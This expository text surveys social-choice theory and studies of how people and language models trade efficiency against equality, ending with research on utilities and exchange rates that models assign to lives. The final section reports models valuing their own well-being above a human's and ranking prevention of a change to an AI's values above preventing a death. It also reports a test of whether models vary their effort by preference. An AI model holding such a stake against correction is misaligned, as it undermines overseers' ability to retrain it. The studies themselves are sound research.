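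A developer who accepts such assumptions and knows each person's values can make much stronger guarantees. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that each person's welfare is then a linear function of a list of numbers that summarises the effects of the system's choices. The developer can maximise total welfare while limiting how much any individual or group may lose compared with a system that chooses at random. If the limit is set at zero, nobody would be worse off than under random choice.

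The more a system responds to the strength of people's preferences, however, the more people gain by exaggerating them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one way to remove this incentive is to have people vote separately on each question the system will face, counting only which option they prefer. Another is to pick one person at random and follow that person's values. Under either method, if everybody has the same values, the system does what is best by those values. But voting discards the information about strength that maximising the sum requires. Random selection gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, but it would never select an outcome that is slightly worse for the chosen person and far better for everyone else.

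## How people and AI models choose between efficiency and equality

A developer who follows people's votes, or picks one person at random and follows that person's values, will get only as much equality as those people want. Researchers have studied what people choose when more equality means a smaller total, and have since given language models similar choices.

### Choosing a principle before knowing one's place

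Rawls expected people behind a veil of ignorance to choose maximin, and Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest average. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested these predictions with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. In their experiments, described in *Choosing Justice* (1992), groups of five discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one. The experimenters then assigned each member to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. The table shows what 81 groups chose, and which of the earlier policies P (5, 5, 5), Q (10, 7, 2) and R (8, 5, 4) is best under each principle.

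| Principle | Policy selected | Groups choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Q | About one in eight |
| Highest lowest income (maximin) | P | One group |
| Highest average, with a minimum income | R, if the minimum is 4 | Nearly four in five |
| Highest average, with a limit on the gap between top and bottom | R, if the limit is 4 | Fewer than one in ten |

Most groups therefore chose a principle between those of the two philosophers, which was to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum. This principle never selects a dominated outcome, because any Pareto improvement would also meet the minimum and would have a higher average. A principle that limits the gap between the best off and the worst off can select a dominated outcome. With a limit of 3, it ranks (4, 4, 4) above R, which is a case of levelling down.

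In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) had about 2,500 people choose a principle for an AI assistant. The participants played an online game in which some members of a group harvested trees on richer plots than others. The assistant could help whoever would harvest the most with its help, or help the worst-off members, which would make the total harvest smaller. People who didn't yet know which plot they would have chose to help the worst off more often than people who did, and attitudes to risk did not explain the difference. People who chose before learning their plot were also more likely to stand by their choice afterward.

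The participants had only two options, which may explain why this result looks more favourable to Rawls than the earlier one. Someone who wanted a minimum for everyone and the largest total above it would probably have chosen to help the worst off, because that was the closer option.

Results like these bear on theories that justify a principle by claiming that people would agree to it. They can't show that a distribution is just, since even a unanimous group can be mistaken. But if groups behind a veil of ignorance nearly always reject maximin, a defender of maximin has to explain why their choice doesn't count. Rawls's defenders can reply that his parties choose the institutions that will shape their whole lives, while the students were choosing how to divide an afternoon's pay. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim about agreement much harder to test.

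### A redistribution rule put to the vote

Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let players vote on rules after playing under them. In each group of four, one player started with ten coins and the others usually had fewer. Everyone could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund. Suppose the other three players have two coins each:

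| What happens | Rich player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 10 | 2 |
| Everyone contributes everything and gets their own coins back with the growth | 16 | 3.2 |
| Everyone contributes everything and the rule divides the fund equally | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The second row is a Pareto improvement on the first. The third is not, because the rich player loses 3.6 coins, but three of the four players like it best. Equal division also gives people little reason to contribute, since each coin returns only 0.4 to the player who puts it in. If everyone therefore keeps their coins, the result is the first row.

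Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes, using simulated players that imitated human ones. The system learned to reward people mainly for the share of their own coins they contributed, and to give very little to anyone who contributed less than about half. Most players preferred this rule to equal division, to payment in proportion to coins contributed, and to a simpler rule that also rewarded the share contributed. The learned rule reduced inequality while still giving players an incentive to contribute. But because winning required only a majority, the training did not specifically reward protecting a rich player whom the other three could outvote.

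### Averaging the answers to the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018), collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants chose which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it was bound to kill one of them. They tended to save more people rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The survey didn't test whether people would choose a dominated outcome, one that is worse for some people and better for no one, because each option killed people whom the other spared.

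In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning such answers into a decision rule. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as age and the number of people, then averaged the weights. If every participant's weights rank one option above another, the average weights do too, so this method preserves unanimous preferences when the estimates are correct.

It treats minorities less well. Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, summarises an analysis with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton of a population with two groups, each of whose members share the same values. They find that a minority gets its way less often than its size would suggest. To see why, suppose the minority is 30% of the population and only two features matter. Draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The average arrow points closer to the majority's, and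 the further apart the two groups are, the smaller the minority's share of the decisions on which they disagree:

| Angle between the groups' values | Disputed decisions that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| Close to 0° | 30% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |

These figures are based on the assumption that decisions are spread evenly over all combinations of the two features. The minority therefore loses influence over the decisions where it disagrees most.

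The majority can do even better by misreporting its values. Suppose the groups' values are 90° apart, with the majority caring only about the first feature, with weights of (1, 0), and the minority only about the second, with (0, 1). If the majority claims to dislike the second feature and reports (0.90, −0.43), the average is (0.63, 0), and every disputed decision goes the majority's way. Feffer explains that members of the majority needn't conspire, because each gains from misreporting. The strategy is stable only if the majority is large enough and the groups' values are close enough. Following one randomly chosen participant would give the minority its way 30% of the time, but people may not want a stranger to decide for them.

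### Dividing objects between people

Experiments on dividing objects give a more direct test of whether people will choose a dominated outcome. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate the conflict with three objects and two people. The first person values the objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Three of the possible divisions are:

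| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, with one object thrown away | 35 | 35 |
| Highest lowest value | 45 | 65 |
| Highest total | 80 | 40 |

Hosseini and Khanna gave ten division problems to four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and compared their answers with human answers that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had published in 2007. Each model answered each problem 100 times. People often chose the most equal division, even though it was dominated in nearly all the problems, meaning that another division would have made someone better off and no one worse off. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose a perfectly equal division that had no other merit. GPT-4o proposed it once, and the other models never did.

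The models mostly proposed Pareto-optimal divisions, even very unequal ones, but this doesn't show that they weighed equality against efficiency and chose efficiency. One problem involved three people, three objects and five units of money. Giving each person a suitable object produced values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the second person all the money raised the 40 to 45. This equal division was also Pareto-optimal, and 55.1% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. The models' explanations often described giving objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total but rarely an equal division.

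The results changed when the models could choose from a short list of divisions. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. In two problems where that division was dominated and had no merit other than equality, GPT-4o and Claude both picked it more than 80% of the time, while Gemini and Llama still hardly ever did. GPT-4o and Claude thus almost never produced a dominated outcome for the sake of equality when they had to work out the division themselves, but usually chose one from a list, so a developer who tested only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

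Both people and models also accepted Pareto losses to avoid envy. When every way of assigning a leftover object would have made someone envious, they often threw the object away.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients instead of planners. They used answers from 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of a treasure among four pirates. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others decided whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. The models were far more likely than people to accept a swap that benefited both sides. Unlike people, they almost never accepted one that benefited the other pirate at their own expense.

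As recipients, the models were better than people at finding Pareto improvements but less willing to make a sacrifice. It is hard to know how much of the human behaviour was generosity, because people can make mistakes when comparing the values of ten objects. The wording of the question also mattered. The three models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined reasoned about their own payoff when offered a swap, but compared their share with a fair share when asked whether it was acceptable. Newer models did not match people's answers more closely overall. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

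### Models that hand out work

In practice, an allocator makes many decisions in a row and learns from the results. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 20 models. Each model assigned tasks, which were mathematics and general knowledge questions, to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds in each of 63 cases. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and the benchmark treats each task as a work opportunity that benefits whoever receives it. Giving most tasks to the most able recipients raises the return, measured as correct answers relative to cost. Spreading the tasks out raises equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. The overall score multiplies equality by return in each case.

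The table compares three of the models with two simple rules. One rule always picks the recipient with the fewest tasks so far, and the other picks from those with the best returns so far.

| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Fewest tasks first | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
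| Best returns first | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Both rules scored higher than all 20 models, and random assignment, which scored 27.6, beat 15 of them. Any division of a fixed number of tasks is Pareto-optimal among the recipients, since one can get more only if another gets fewer. The frontier that matters here is between equality and return, and most models were well inside it. Fifteen of the 20, including GPT-5-High, did worse on both values than some other model. An allocator that used the first rule in 35 of the 63 cases, chosen at random, and the second in the other 28 would have averaged about 0.64 for equality and about 76 for return, and no model matched either figure. In those 28 cases, however, a few recipients would have received nearly all the work.

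Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models had a strong utilitarian orientation. Their low equality scores fit that description, but a competent utilitarian would have achieved returns much closer to 122. The models also relied on public ratings of the recipients' ability that they saw at the start. The worst allocators followed these ratings more closely than the best ones did, and kept giving work to recipients with high ratings but moderate results. At least part of the inequality therefore came from poor judgment and brought no extra return.

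Prompts shifted the balance. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on the five best and five worst models:

| Addition to the instructions | Average change in equality | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.3 |
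| A penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Evidence and social norms in favour of fairness | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Fairness as a value of the model's own | +0.02 | −1.0 |

On average, the models accepted lower returns in exchange for more equality. But DeepSeek-V3 achieved more of both when promised a reward, so without that promise it was not on the Pareto frontier, where one can increase only if the other falls. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may allocate better, but the comparison with simple rules is worth repeating for them. A developer who can state the desired trade-off may get better results from a few lines of code than from a language model.

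### The price of a life in a model's choices

When two groups both need help, a model's choices may imply that a person in one group counts for more than a person in the other. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this by making models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a utility to each outcome and then a curve for each country X:

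U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives saved, and a and b depend on the country. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a given number in the other. Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln(10) is 2.3. That is roughly the rate the researchers reported for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also found that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

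A rate of ten to one corresponds to giving Americans a tenth of the weight of Japanese people in a weighted sum. All the weights are still positive, so the Pareto criterion can't rule out this kind of bias.

The curve is a strange way to value lives, since it makes saving two people instead of one as great an improvement as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. The exchange rate can also depend on the number of lives being compared. If a were 0.8 for Japan and everything else stayed the same, 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 400 American ones, so each Japanese life would be worth four American lives instead of ten.

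Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that the method forces models to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with four answers, each favouring one country over another, and it again preferred some countries to others. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time.

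This is a serious objection to describing the rates as the model's considered values. The forced choices are still informative, because a model with no leaning would favour each country about equally often. A model that has learned to call all lives equal might still favour one country when it has to fill the last place on a rescue flight. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their test shows that the format matters but doesn't give a corrected rate.

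*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models compared 50 outcomes in five settings. They answered the bare question in one, and in the others they chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another, and the implied monetary value of a life varied by a factor of 1.89. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

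Some of the largest shifts may be artefacts, since a ratio changes greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero. But the typical shift is too large to treat a single figure, such as "ten American lives for one Japanese life", as a fixed property of a model.

It is also unclear whether these rankings influence anything else models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the rankings affect how much effort models make. They first confirmed that seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, consistently ranked outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts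 and other texts for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could recognise better work, since they preferred texts written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The models apparently didn't try harder to save the lives they ranked higher. This is somewhat reassuring about a model that writes essays, but less so about one that decides who gets help first. Deciding who gets help is the same kind of choice that produced the rankings, and a consistent leaning could harm people even if it didn't affect the model's other work.
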